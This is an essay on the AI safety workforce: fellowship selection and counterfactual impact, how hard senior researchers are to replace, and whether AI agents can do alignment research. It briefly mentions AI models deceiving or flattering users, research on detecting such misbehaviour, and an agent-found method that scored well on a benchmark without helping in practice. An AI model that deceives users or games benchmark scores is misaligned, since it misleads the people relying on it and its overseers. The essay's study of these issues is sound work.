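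Junior training places refill almost at once. In summer 2026, MATS mentors ranked 189 applicants they would consider taking, and the 63 who didn't get an offer went on a waiting list. Many rejected applicants also try again. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, about 26% of that summer's applicants had applied before, and mentors ranked 15.2% of them, compared with 6.2% of first-timers.

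Smaller programmes have plenty of applicants too. Pivotal Research, which takes about 25 fellows at a time for nine weeks in London, typically admits about 3% of applicants. But several fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for. An organiser of short training camps described a round in which 15 of 100 applicants might pass a fixed standard while the camp had room for 25, so another good applicant would displace nobody.

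Anthropic started its fellowship as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people. According to its jobs page, over 40% of fellows in previous cohorts received a full-time offer, though offers aren't guaranteed. The rate is high partly because the fellowship is also a long work trial. But an offer doesn't necessarily produce a safety researcher, because some fellows may not work on safety at all. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) lists separate tracks for machine learning systems and reinforcement learning in the cohort due to start in January 2027.

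### Where the fellows go

Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* is the largest public dataset on what fellows do after their fellowships. It covers 647 people from nine fellowships, a third of them from MATS. About 80% were working in AI safety, and another 30 or so (4.5%) were at leading AI companies but not explicitly on safety teams.

The 80% figure is probably too high. Clay found the people through LinkedIn, where someone who left the field has less reason to mention an AI safety fellowship. The dataset also includes people who were still in a fellowship. Clay had no formal definition of working in AI safety, judged cases by eye with help from AI tools, and warned readers to treat the result as rough.

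The size of the field raises further doubt. AI safety organisations grew by about 700 people between 2022 and 2025. If 80% of the fellows who finish in 2026 stayed, at least 1,600 people would need something to do in a field that employed 1,100 the year before. Double counting explains some of the gap, and the field may be growing much faster than it was. Some of those who "stay" must also be doing independent research on short grants, or another fellowship. In Clay's data, 11% of fellows did another fellowship afterwards (7% for MATS and 20% for ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge). Some people may just need six months of training instead of three, but this still means that fellows who finish are not always ready for a job or able to find one.

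### How long does a lost place take to refill?

An employer can fill a junior post from the latest group of graduates within months. To replace a senior researcher without taking one from another safety organisation, the field usually has to wait for a junior to become senior.

A small model with invented numbers shows how slow this can be. Suppose each senior researcher supervises three juniors, 30% of juniors become senior after four years, and 10% of seniors leave each year. If a quarter of the juniors finish their four years in any given year, each senior produces 3 × 0.3 ÷ 4 = 0.225 new seniors a year. Subtracting the 0.1 who leave, the number of seniors grows by 12.5% a year. In general:

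growth = (juniors per senior × share who become senior ÷ years it takes) − share of seniors who leave each year

If a senior leaves and nobody takes over her three places, the field loses 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 future seniors for every four years the places stay empty.

| Change to the example | Growth in seniors per year | Years to double | Future seniors lost per training cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | 6 | 0.9 |
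| Two juniors per senior | 5% | 14 | 0.6 |
| Five juniors per senior | 27.5% | 3 | 1.5 |
| 15% become senior | 1.25% | 56 | 0.45 |
| Training takes six years | 5% | 14 | 0.9 |
| 20% of seniors leave each year | 2.5% | 28 | 0.9 |

Nobody seems to have measured any of these quantities, and the answer is very sensitive to them. If fewer than about 13% of juniors became senior, the number of seniors would shrink.

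The 12.5% growth rate is also too high for the long run. In a growing field the latest intakes are the largest, so less than a quarter of juniors finish in a given year, and growth settles at about 9.5%. In the corrected model, losing one senior today leaves the field about two seniors short after eight years, because some of the juniors she would have trained would by then have been training others. The gap keeps widening unless someone else trains those juniors.

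In this model, having more applicants or fellows does not increase the number of seniors, because the number of supervisors limits how many juniors can learn. In reality, some seniors come from universities or the rest of the software industry, and some juniors learn with little guidance. Fellowships can also produce supervisors directly. Several MATS mentors have said that supervising fellows helped them become research leads, and AI Safety Camp, a part-time online programme, lets fairly inexperienced people lead projects.

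The model could help explain why employers complained to MATS about a shortage of supervisors. The number of technical researchers doubled between 2022 and 2025, which is about 26% a year. If the number of seniors had grown by only 12.5% a year over that time, a field that began with three juniors per senior would have ended with 4.6. The headcounts don't separate juniors from seniors, though, so nobody can check whether this happened.

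### Did the programme add anyone?

A fellowship could place all its graduates in safety jobs and still add nobody to the field. In 2026, an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety argued that a placement counts as growth only if the graduate would not otherwise have reached the field and the employer would not otherwise have hired someone equally good.

Suppose a programme places 80 of its 100 graduates in safety jobs, and 24 of them (30%) would not otherwise have entered the field. If employers would have filled half of those 24 posts equally well without them, the programme has added 12 researchers. This figure is slightly too low, because a displaced runner-up may find another safety job.

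The specialist then audited what 17 programmes had published. None had compared its graduates with rejected applicants or any other group. Two gave response rates for the surveys behind their claims, and one gave its full cost per result. Two published caveats alongside their main figure, and none had said before a cohort began how it would measure success. The specialist used AI to find the documents and then checked each figure against the original page.

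The specialist counted at least $70 million in funding for these programmes, and the best-funded ones tended to give the fewest details. The audit covers only public evidence, and MATS replied that Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times without publishing the results. After the audit, a programme called ML4Good published an assessment that included a response rate and a cost per result but had no comparison group.

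MATS has published more data than most training programmes. In 2024, it surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 (46%) replied. Of those, 78% were doing alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend), either for an organisation or independently. The share among all the alumni surveyed could be anywhere from 36%, if none of those who didn't reply were doing such work, to 90%, if all of them were.

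The survey also asked what difference the programme had made. Again 78% said that at least one of their publications "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. This result is hard to use because it combines the two answers, and almost anyone could say "possibly". The most common kind of publication was a post on the discussion site LessWrong, which takes much less work than a conference paper. Alumni were also judging a programme that had paid most of them and introduced many to their collaborators.

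The same survey found that 30% of alumni would have taken part without any stipend. The audit treated this as a warning sign, because people that motivated would probably have entered the field anyway. This is plausible, but entering the field doesn't guarantee doing useful work in it. In winter 2023–24, MATS asked its fellows what they might otherwise have been doing and let them choose more than one answer. Of those fellows, 24% chose independent alignment research without a mentor, 13% chose it with a mentor, and 21% chose a technology company job outside alignment. So at least 24% might have been doing alignment research anyway, but mostly without supervision.

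In a later survey, from 2025, 32 alumni credited MATS with better research or technical skills, 30 with a stronger CV, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. The survey received only 123 replies, and successful alumni were more likely to answer, according to the analysis. As with the French job counselling, a stronger CV or a reference may mostly help alumni get jobs ahead of other people, unless it also helps employers choose better.

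The organisers of a large introductory course made a more modest estimate of their own effect. They counted 123 people from the 2022 course who now work roughly full time on AI safety, including 18 who already did when it began. They looked at the other 105 people's earlier career plans and later survey answers, and estimated that 20 of them, about one in five, would not be in the field without the course.

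### AI Safety Camp and the cost of a researcher

Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* (2024) went beyond asking participants by tracking 101 people from three online camps. Of these, 21 had published nothing on AI or AI safety before the camp but did so afterwards, not counting their camp project. Excluding people with earlier research experience in AI or related fields left eight (7.9%) who had plausibly changed course because of the camp. The assessors estimated the share at 5–10% and gave that range a 70% chance of being right.

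The organisers had proposed spending $60,000 to $300,000 a year, and the assessors assumed about 100 participants. This works out to $6,000 to $60,000 per new researcher. The range in their summary is narrower, at $12,000 to $30,000, because they matched the smaller budget with the 5% rate and the larger one with 10%. That makes sense only if a better-funded camp persuades more people to change course.

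The assessors also surveyed participants from all camps, and 4 of the 24 who replied said the camp had been pivotal. If those four were the only ones of the 249 participants to change course, the rate would be 1.6%, and each new researcher would cost between $37,500 and $187,500. That assumption is deliberately pessimistic, but 7.9% may be optimistic. The assessors acknowledged that the camp attracts people already interested in AI safety, so some of the eight may have entered the field without it. A single publication was also enough to be counted, and the assessors did not try to judge the quality of anyone's research.

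The assessment was only partly independent. The organisers commissioned it, and Holton and Yagudin, who wrote it, disclosed that Arb's directors were former participants. One of Arb's co-founders appears in it as a typical example of a researcher the camp produced. Still, the camp published the unflattering estimates along with the others, and according to the audit it was the only one of the 17 programmes to commission an outside assessment and publish it in full.

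For comparison, the assessors looked at grants from a fund that supports people working on AI safety. Grants for newcomers to learn the necessary skills averaged $53,000 a year, and paying a researcher cost about $80,000 a year. The camp looks cheap next to these figures, but it works with people at an earlier stage, and someone still has to train, supervise and pay them afterwards. A commenter from MATS objected to comparing the cost of producing a researcher with the cost of employing one, since a researcher has to be produced before a funder can employ them. The cost per researcher also can't show whether the second condition is met, because a new researcher costs the same even if they displace an equally good one.

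### Comparing people on either side of the cutoff

The audit proposed a better test. Where a programme scores applicants and admits those above a cutoff, someone who just got in is probably very similar to someone who just missed. If the first group is much more likely to be working in AI safety a year and a half later, the programme probably made the difference. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design. In symbols:

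effect at the cutoff = average outcome just above it − average outcome just below it

The test relies on selection scores predicting performance only roughly, so that a difference of a point or two is mostly luck. It also works when the cutoff isn't arbitrary, as in a programme that admits everyone above a fixed standard, provided that reviewers don't raise their favourites' scores to get them in.

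Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of applicants just above the cutoff end up in AI safety and 55% of those just below it do. A programme that published only its placement rate would report 70%, but its offer raised the rate by only 15 percentage points. Some of the rejected applicants will have done a different fellowship or got into the same one later. If 90% of applicants just above the cutoff and 30% of those just below it did a fellowship, the effect of taking part is 15 ÷ (0.9 − 0.3), or 25 points.

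*The effects of an early career international mobility grant on scientific performance* used this method to compare applicants who narrowly won a Dutch research council grant with those who narrowly missed it. The outcomes included how much they published and whether they left academia. A fellowship could make the same comparison by using records it already has and looking up applicants' careers on LinkedIn, although it would need their consent or another legal basis for using the data.

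The right cutoff to use is less obvious at MATS. In summer 2026, a composite score removed nearly 1,200 applicants before mentors saw them, but mentors ranked almost nobody from just above that cutoff, so passing it hardly changed an applicant's chance of becoming a fellow. The decisive cutoffs came later, when each group of mentors ranked its own applicants. A study would have to combine all those short lists, measuring how far each applicant ranked above or below the last person on their list to get an offer.

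Small sample sizes are a more serious problem. Even a simple comparison needs about 160 people on each side to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 70% and 55%. A regression discontinuity design needs several times as many, because it must also account for outcomes improving as scores rise. MATS made 126 offers in one summer and Pivotal has about 25 places, so several programmes would have to pool their data, which would make it harder to tell which of them works. A study that was too small might miss a real effect, and funders could wrongly conclude that the programme had failed.

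Some people suggested that programmes hold a lottery among applicants they can't tell apart. MATS replied that its mentors are unpaid volunteers who choose their own fellows, and that weaker fellows would waste their time. It added that its most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear, and that it thinks AI may reach human-level ability within a few years. These objections are reasonable, but a study of past applicants would avoid most of them.

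Even a very large study of this kind could be badly misleading on the second condition. Imagine 100 fellows and 100 near-misses, with 60 people in each group who would have found jobs without the fellowship. If the fellowship helps fellows take 10 jobs from near-misses, 70 fellows and 50 near-misses end up with jobs. The measured effect would be 20 percentage points, even though the total number of people in jobs is still 120. The economists in France could detect this displacement because they also had areas without the programme, but AI safety is in effect one labour market.

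The best way to check the second condition is probably to ask employers, when they hire a graduate, who else reached the final round and what they would have done without this candidate. None of the 17 programmes had published anything like this. The closest example the audit found was from 80,000 Hours, which noted 15 cases in which it suggested someone an organisation was not otherwise considering and the organisation hired them.

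### Speed, and the best few

MATS says that its main aim is to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, and that many of its fellows might have entered the field later without it. Bringing people in sooner can be worth as much as adding people who would never have come. If a programme brings 100 people into the field nine months sooner, it gains 75 years of research. If another brings in 20 people who would never have come, and each stays for four years, it gains 80. If only the next three years matter, the first programme is better.

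The cutoff design can also measure this, by comparing how long people on each side take to get their first safety job. But someone who arrives nine months sooner may take a post from another person nine months sooner, so displacement may offset the gain. Even a programme that sped nobody up could shorten employers' searches by picking out good candidates, and employers with few people to read applications might value that a good deal.

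Others object that the test covers the wrong people. The organiser of the 15-person camp expected that, in many rounds, the best three participants would achieve more than the other 12 combined. A cutoff comparison would measure the camp's effect on the fifteenth and sixteenth applicants, who are about equally good, but not on the top three, for whom the organiser runs the camp. The evaluation specialist replied that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help.

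Suppose the camp's best three participants would each produce 10 units of research value and the other twelve would each produce 2, for totals of 30 and 24. Suppose also that each of the best three had a 10% chance of not entering the field without the camp, and each of the others a 40% chance. The camp then adds 3 units through the best three and 9.6 through the others. If the chance for the best three is 30% instead, the camp adds 9 units through them, about as much as through the others. So even if a few people produce most of the value, how much the camp adds still depends on whether they needed it to enter the field, which nobody has measured.

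Founders are the strongest candidates for an exception. One respondent to the 2024 alumni survey wrote that Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, would not exist without MATS. If that is right, it may matter more than dozens of placements, because a new organisation creates posts instead of filling existing ones. Checking this would require knowing what the founders would have done without MATS, and whether someone else would have started a similar organisation with the same money.

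## Why are senior researchers harder to replace, and what is lost when one leaves?

Employers told MATS that they are short of supervisors. This shortage limits how many fellowship graduates the field can use, even when there is money to pay them. An organisation that grows too fast can also overwhelm the senior researchers it already has.

Employers in this position look for people who need little supervision. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one hour a week of a senior researcher's time is worth 1 unit of research value a year. An independent researcher who produces 6 units a year and needs one hour a week of that time adds a net 5 units a year. A junior researcher who produces 4 units in his first year but needs eight hours a week leaves his employer 4 units worse off that year. If he then produces 7 units a year and needs only three hours a week, he adds a net 4 units in each later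 year, so his employer breaks even after two years and gains only from the third.

If a junior researcher leaves after one year, his first employer has paid for training that benefits the next one. An employer that expects AI to reach human-level ability soon will also give less weight to his third year. Each employer therefore has a reason to hire researchers who are already independent and leave the training to others. But if they all do this, fewer juniors gain the experience they need to work independently, and the shortage continues. This explanation goes a little further than MATS, which wrote mainly that organisations short of supervisors must avoid hiring mistakes.

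Juniors who have become independent may also struggle to prove it. Some employers told MATS that a three-month fellowship is often too short to distinguish people who can work alone from people who do well only under close supervision. They put little trust in ordinary academic references, because every professor describes their students as brilliant. MATS suggested that mentors write structured evaluations covering independence, speed, communication and research taste (the ability to pick promising questions and set priorities without constant guidance). Other employers wanted four-week work trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people. A trial that short might show whether someone fits into a team, but it could hardly show whether they can choose a good research question.

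### How demand changed between 2024 and 2025

MATS began its 2024 interviews partly to check a common claim that AI safety is mainly short of research leaders. It found this true mostly of medium-sized organisations, and even those often needed management skills more than new ideas. One interviewee, asked whether their organisation could use another person with big ideas, said the ideas would have to be very good, because plenty of such people had poor ones. Around the same time, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how AI models work internally, described manager as its most important opening and expected a lack of managers to limit its growth.

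By late 2025 the emphasis had moved towards research judgement. MATS argued that training people to set research agendas may be worth more than training them to work on existing ones. Teichman commented that AI companies still wanted iterators, but preferably ones who could also do some of a connector's work, or who at least had extreme research taste. The companies expected AI to do much of the routine experimenting.

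A senior researcher's management may be easier to replace than their research judgement, because managers can come from outside AI safety. Google DeepMind has separated the two roles, with people managers and research leads. If a senior researcher who did both jobs leaves, the employer may find someone to run the team fairly quickly but still have nobody to decide what it should study.

The two rounds of interviews are weak evidence of a trend, since neither included counts and different people conducted each round. The 2024 interviewees also disagreed about what the field would need in future. Many interviewees were senior themselves, and their pay and standing benefit from the belief that senior people are scarce.

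An employer that says it has too few supervisors may also have senior researchers who would rather do their own research than supervise. If so, hiring another senior with the same preference would not help much. To check, we would need to know how many juniors each senior supervises and how many hours a week that takes, but no organisation seems to have published these figures.

### Research, juniors and agendas

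A senior researcher's value comes from her own research, the extra work juniors do because of her, and any research agenda or organisation she starts.

A senior researcher's own research is the part of her work most like a junior's. A successor can usually continue a project that has a written plan, working code and clean data. The employer loses any ideas she has not written down, though she may pursue them in her next job.

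The value she adds through juniors can be larger. One of MATS's 2024 interviewers estimated that a manager lets a team take on five to ten more iterators and is responsible for roughly half of the team's output. That would make a manager worth 2.5 to 5 employees. The figure of one half is a guess, and the estimate holds only if the employer could not have hired those people without the manager.

When a senior researcher leaves, the loss in junior output depends on whether the other seniors have time to supervise her juniors. Suppose four seniors each guide four juniors, and each junior produces 6 units a year, for a total of 96. One senior leaves, and the other three divide her juniors among themselves. If they have time to spare, the total barely falls. If the extra load lowers every junior's output to 5, the total falls to 80. The organisation then loses 16 units a year, two thirds of the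 24 her team had produced, even though every junior still has a job and a supervisor.

A successor can take over supervising the juniors, but finding one may take months. Suppose the search takes nine months, during which the four juniors get little help and each work at a rate of 3 units a year. Under a successor who is still learning about the projects, they each work at a rate of 5. In the year after the senior leaves, the juniors produce 14 units instead of 24. If her own research was worth 5 units a year and the successor is 80% as good at it, another 4 units are lost. In this example, most of the loss is in the juniors' work.

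When a researcher has founded an agenda or organisation, AI safety may lose much less if she leaves today than it would have lost if she had never joined. Someone has to start an agenda before others can take it over, but once it is public and other people are working on it, it can survive without its founder. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, also works on methods that Redwood Research pioneered, so that research would probably continue if Redwood's founders left.

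Someone else might later have had the idea behind a senior researcher's agenda, just as Newton and Leibniz each developed calculus independently. Suppose 50 researchers work on an agenda that would have appeared two years later without its founder. If they would have been 80% as productive on other questions during those two years, the founder has added the equivalent of 20 years of one researcher's work (50 × 2 × 0.2). If they would have been just as productive, she has added nothing by starting the agenda.

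### What happens when a star scientist dies

A senior researcher's value is hard to estimate from an ordinary resignation, because people often resign when the work is going badly. Economists have therefore studied sudden deaths, which do not depend on how the research was going.

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010), in *Superstar Extinction*, studied 112 eminent life scientists who died unexpectedly at 67 or younger while still active in research. They compared 5,267 of the scientists' co-authors at American medical schools with similar co-authors of eminent scientists who had not died. After a death, the co-authors' yearly output of papers, weighted by the standing of the journals, fell by about 8%, or about 5% excluding papers written with the dead scientist. The decline became statistically clear after three or four years and showed no sign of reversing.

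Each star had 47 such co-authors on average, so a 5% fall in their output was roughly equivalent to two or three of them stopping work. By the time of the death, the typical star had published about 1.6 times as many papers as the typical co-author. On this rough count, the loss of co-authors' output was larger than the loss of the star's own papers.

The cause seems to have been a loss of ideas more than of money or contacts. By the paper's estimates, co-authors who worked on the most similar topics lost about 17%, and the rest about 6%. Co-authors of heavily cited stars also seemed to lose more than those of less cited ones. It made no clear difference whether the star controlled a lot of funding or worked at the same institution as the co-author. Younger co-authors lost more than older ones, and co-authors more than 25 years past their degree showed no clear effect.

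We can learn little about supervision from these results. Azoulay and colleagues warned that they had studied established staff, not trainees. About 8% of the co-authors were former trainees of the star. They did no worse than the others, but they had already found permanent jobs. A student who loses a supervisor halfway through a doctorate may be in a very different position.

A scientist's co-authors also produce only part of the work in a field. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active, some after a long illness. They used software that groups papers by topic to identify the small subfields where each scientist had worked, and compared them with similar subfields whose leading scientist survived.

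Former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the affected subfields, while people who had never worked with the star published 8.6% more. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers beforehand, so the smaller rise among everyone else made up for their decline. Overall activity rose by about 5%, which was statistically indistinguishable from no change. The additional papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited, and they drew on newer work from outside the subfield. Most were written by researchers who had published little or nothing there before.

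This is the best evidence against the idea that a leading researcher is irreplaceable. A star can apparently discourage outsiders just by being active in the field, since few of these scientists had the power to block anyone. Only three of the 452 had recently sat on the panels that award government grants, and another three had edited journals. More outsiders entered the field after the most accomplished stars died, and fewer seemed to enter where the star's collaborators controlled funding.

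But the subfield's recovery overstates how fully others replaced the star. Azoulay and colleagues excluded the star's own papers from their counts, so the totals don't reflect the loss of those papers. They also found that the newcomers did not publish more overall, because they published less in the subfields they had come from. That lost work has to be subtracted from what they added, as with a runner-up who leaves another job. The newcomers may still have improved science if their new work was better than the old, but the study did not establish whether it was.

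### The professors whom the Nazis dismissed

The evidence on juniors comes from a different kind of shock. In 1933 and 1934, the Nazi government removed about 18% of Germany's mathematics professors, according to Times Higher Education. Some departments lost several of their best people and others lost nobody, for reasons unrelated to how well their students were doing. In *Quality matters*, Waldinger (2010) used these differences to estimate how much professors' quality affects doctoral students.

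When the quality of a department's professors was one standard deviation higher, a student was 13 percentage points more likely to publish the dissertation in a top journal, 10 points more likely to become a full professor, and 16 points more likely to write something that other researchers cited. The dismissals most harmed the careers of students who had been working with highly cited professors.

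The professors who kept their jobs seem to have managed much better. In *Peer effects in science*, Waldinger followed physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities from 1925 to 1938 and found no evidence that losing colleagues in the same department made them less productive. An earlier version of the paper reports that professors' work did depend strongly on the quality of their co-authors, wherever those co-authors were. This fits what happened to the co-authors of the life scientists who died, for whom being in the same building also made no clear difference.

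Established researchers can turn to a network outside their own institution, while students mostly depend on the people around them. If AI safety is similar, a senior researcher's departure harms the juniors on her team more than it harms her senior colleagues.

The departments did not recover quickly. In *Bombs, brains, and science*, Waldinger (2016) compared the dismissals with the damage that Allied bombing did to university buildings. Losing 10% of a department's scientific talent lowered its output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, and the decline persisted in the long run. Losing 10% of its facilities lowered output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and that decline was temporary. Since the remaining professors were about as productive as before, the lasting decline probably came from the loss of the dismissed professors' own work, weaker successors, and students who learned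 less.

Many of the dismissed scientists continued their work abroad, so the loss to Germany was also greater than the loss to science. German universities found it unusually hard to replace them because the government had removed much of the pool they normally hired from, and persecution kept others away. A safety organisation that loses one researcher to a competitor has a much easier search.

### Does it take a star?

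A 2018 study of typical American inventors by Jaravel, Petkova and Bell suggests that the deaths of ordinary collaborators have larger effects than Azoulay and colleagues suspected. Using tax and patent records, they found that eight years after an inventor died prematurely, the inventor's former collaborators earned 4% less than they otherwise would have, and their patents, weighted by citations, were down by 15%. The effect came mainly from close-knit teams whose members had become better at working with one another over time.

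Some of what makes a person hard to replace is experience working with particular colleagues, which doesn't depend on rank. A junior researcher who has worked closely with the same colleague for five years may be harder to replace than a senior one who arrived last month. Much of the AI safety workforce joined in the past few years, so fewer teams have had time to develop this shared experience.

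Jäger and Heining studied about 34,000 unexpected deaths of workers at German firms across the whole economy. After a death, firms on average raised the remaining workers' wages and kept those workers longer, which suggests that they were filling the gap. If a firm could easily have hired an equivalent person from outside, the death should not have changed what it paid everyone else. The effects were larger where few people outside the firm did the same kind of work.

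When a worker died, wages rose for colleagues in the same occupation. But when the worker was highly skilled or specialised, wages fell for colleagues in other occupations, presumably because they became less productive. Two juniors who run the same kind of experiment are like colleagues in the same occupation, since each can do some of the other's work. A senior researcher and the juniors she supervises are more like a specialised worker and colleagues in other occupations.

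### How far this applies to AI safety

Azoulay and colleagues advised against applying the findings of their 2010 study to fields where researchers organise their work differently. The study covered the life sciences, which have hundreds of thousands of researchers and settled methods. Its typical star had published about 140 papers by age 57, and few people in AI safety have a comparable record.

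Losses may be larger in AI safety. When a life scientist died, thousands of qualified people could still enter the subfield, but a safety team of nine may be the only one working on its question. Juniors, whom the German dismissals hurt most, make up a growing share of the safety field if its supervisors are as scarce as MATS reports. Delay may also do more harm. Outsiders took several years to make up for the work that the life scientists' collaborators stopped doing, and a safety problem may become urgent sooner than that.

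Other features of the field suggest smaller losses. Knowledge about AI models goes out of date quickly, so a newcomer needs less time to catch up with someone who has been in the field for ten years. The much larger field of machine learning has many capable researchers who could move into safety, although they may choose questions that interest them over questions that would reduce danger. A researcher who resigns, unlike one who dies, can also keep working. If she joins another safety organisation, the field keeps her ideas and much of her ability to supervise, and loses mainly the time she needs to settle in and her old team's experience of working with her.

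### The departures from OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike. Both resigned in mid-May 2024. Within days, OpenAI had dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other research groups.

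Before the end of the month, Leike joined Anthropic, where he said his new team would continue the same mission. Several of his former colleagues also went there. Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the team whom OpenAI had dismissed in April, started an investment firm. Others stayed, and some of the research continued at OpenAI. In June 2024, the company published a large study of the internal workings of GPT-4, with Sutskever and Leike among its authors. Bowen Baker, another former member of the team, led research there in 2025 on spotting misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning.

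John Schulman, another co-founder of similar standing, took over OpenAI's alignment work, but he left for Anthropic in August, less than three months later. Even if he had stayed, OpenAI would have lost some of his other work, since he had been leading the team that refined its models after their initial training.

The team did not survive the loss of its leaders, but a lack of support from the company may also have contributed. Leike said publicly that safety had taken second place to new products at OpenAI, and that his team had been struggling to get computing power. Fortune reported that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and never provided the promised fifth. If these accounts are right, the work would have suffered even if both leaders had stayed. Schulman, however, said when he left that the company's leaders were committed to alignment research and that he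 was not leaving for lack of support.

Suppose the team would have produced 100 units of research value a year with its leaders and the promised computing power, and that its former members at OpenAI produced 40 after the break-up. An outsider can't tell from that fall alone how much of it was due to the departures. If the lack of computing power alone would have cut the output to 40, the departures did not reduce OpenAI's safety research, and the field gained whatever the leaders achieved elsewhere. If the company would have provided the computing power had the leaders stayed, the departures reduced OpenAI's safety research by up to 60 units a year.

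The causes may also have affected each other. When a company cares less about safety, its safety leaders have a reason to leave, and their departure leaves nobody of their rank to argue for the work. Headcounts don't help much in separating the causes, because one tally of OpenAI's safety staff is eight times the other.

Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic would not solve the problem, because the researchers chose to move to a company they expected to support their work. A better test would be senior researchers' absences for reasons unrelated to their employer's plans, such as parental leave, illness or a refused visa. An organisation could compare what a team's juniors produced during the absence with what they produced before and after, and with the work of teams whose seniors were present throughout.

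## Can AI systems do the work of a missing researcher?

When a safety researcher leaves or turns down a job, the employer can now give some of the work to an AI system instead of a runner-up. An AI system that does what she would have done is a substitute for her, and it reduces the loss from leaving the post empty. A system can also be a complement, making the person who directs it more productive and so increasing the loss if that person leaves. The same system can be a substitute for a junior researcher and a complement to a senior one.

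Suppose, with invented numbers, that on each project a senior researcher spends two weeks choosing the question and checking the result, and a junior researcher spends ten weeks running the experiments. In a 50-week year, one senior and three juniors complete 15 projects, and the senior spends her other 20 weeks on supervision. If AI could run the experiments just as well without supervision, the senior would have time for 25 projects.

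| Who does the work | Projects a year | Lost if a junior leaves | Lost if the senior leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior chooses, juniors run experiments | 15 | 5 | 15 |
| Senior chooses, AI runs experiments | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| AI does both | as many as the computing budget allows | 0 | 0 |

Automating the experiments raises the senior's value by two thirds and leaves the juniors with nothing to do. If AI could instead choose questions and check results but not run experiments, each extra junior would add five projects without using any of a senior's time, and the shortage of supervisors would hardly matter.

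The 25 projects also need computing power. If the budget covers only 15, the senior researcher's spare time adds no projects, though she could spend it choosing better questions.

AI can make the runner-up more productive too. If it doubled the output of both candidates in the original hiring example, from 10 and 7 to 20 and 14, the runner-up would still produce 70% as much as the first choice. But the gap between them would grow from 3 units to 6, so hiring a senior researcher could add more than before even if they were just as replaceable.

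### Experiments with a clear target

AI systems already do well at research when someone else has set the goal and there is a score to improve. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from Anthropic and its fellowship, tested AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) on ten known faults in AI models, such as deceiving users or giving in to their mistaken opinions. For each fault, five agents read the literature, proposed ways to train the fault out of a small model, and tried them for up to 48 hours. Benchmarks, standard tests with a numerical score, measured their progress.

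The agents reduced all ten faults, and their best methods also worked on larger models and on a test the agents had never seen. Twenty-eight researchers, with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and together they covered seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, not counting the computing power for its experiments, while the researchers received $150 an hour.

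Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scores, so luck probably raised it.

They also started 30 runs from the researchers' ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well, so an experienced researcher's advice on method seems to add little to this kind of work. But people had already decided which faults mattered and how to measure them, which is much of what the senior researcher does in the two-task example.

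A high score doesn't guarantee a useful result. In an Anthropic experiment, AI agents worked on how well a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that the agents closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best expected performance, at a cost of about $18,000, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. But The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the winning method made no statistically significant difference when Anthropic tried it on its own production model.

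### Choosing the question

AI does worse when there is no score to guide it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton), also from Anthropic, tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher preferred. Ten researchers scored AI-written proposals, and the test used 92 pairs on which one researcher had a clear and confident preference. Other researchers' scores matched that preference an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched it 60% of the time, and the other models' results were within the margin of error of guessing.

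Even the 60% may be partly due to luck. If all 19 models tested had guessed independently, there would be roughly a one in three chance that at least one would score this high. But Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it could reason for longer, which is some evidence of real skill.

The researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time before they discussed the proposals and before Baig and colleagues set aside the less confident judgements, so a model that disagrees with them is not necessarily wrong. Because researchers disagree this often, a senior researcher's successor will probably choose different questions.

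In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had agents carry out whole research projects on the central questions of two unpublished conference papers, one on the personas that language models adopt and one on detecting changes in data. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus computing power for experiments. The papers' original authors graded the results as if for a conference and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

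The agents did all the engineering, and their first hypotheses resembled the researchers' own, but they made poor decisions about what to do next. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers pointed out serious flaws, the agents mostly added caveats instead of starting again. A different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made many of the same mistakes on one of the questions.

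Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written what they were reading. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence. Newer models have since come out, but *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) found a related weakness in several of them in October. Six models proposed 415 small experiments based on seven recent papers, and AI auditors judged 194 of them sound, valuable and new. The models' top choices matched the auditors' favourites more often than random picks would have, but there was no evidence that they did better than the experiment each model had written down first.

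*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu et al., 2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals, based on research up to the end of 2025, with papers that people published in 2026. The proposals matched the ideas in those papers only about 18% as well as the papers matched one another. This figure may understate what AI can do, because several of the models were small and cheap, and an original proposal would also count as a mismatch. However, when experts compared proposals and papers without knowing which were which, they rated the proposals that matched no human paper lowest.

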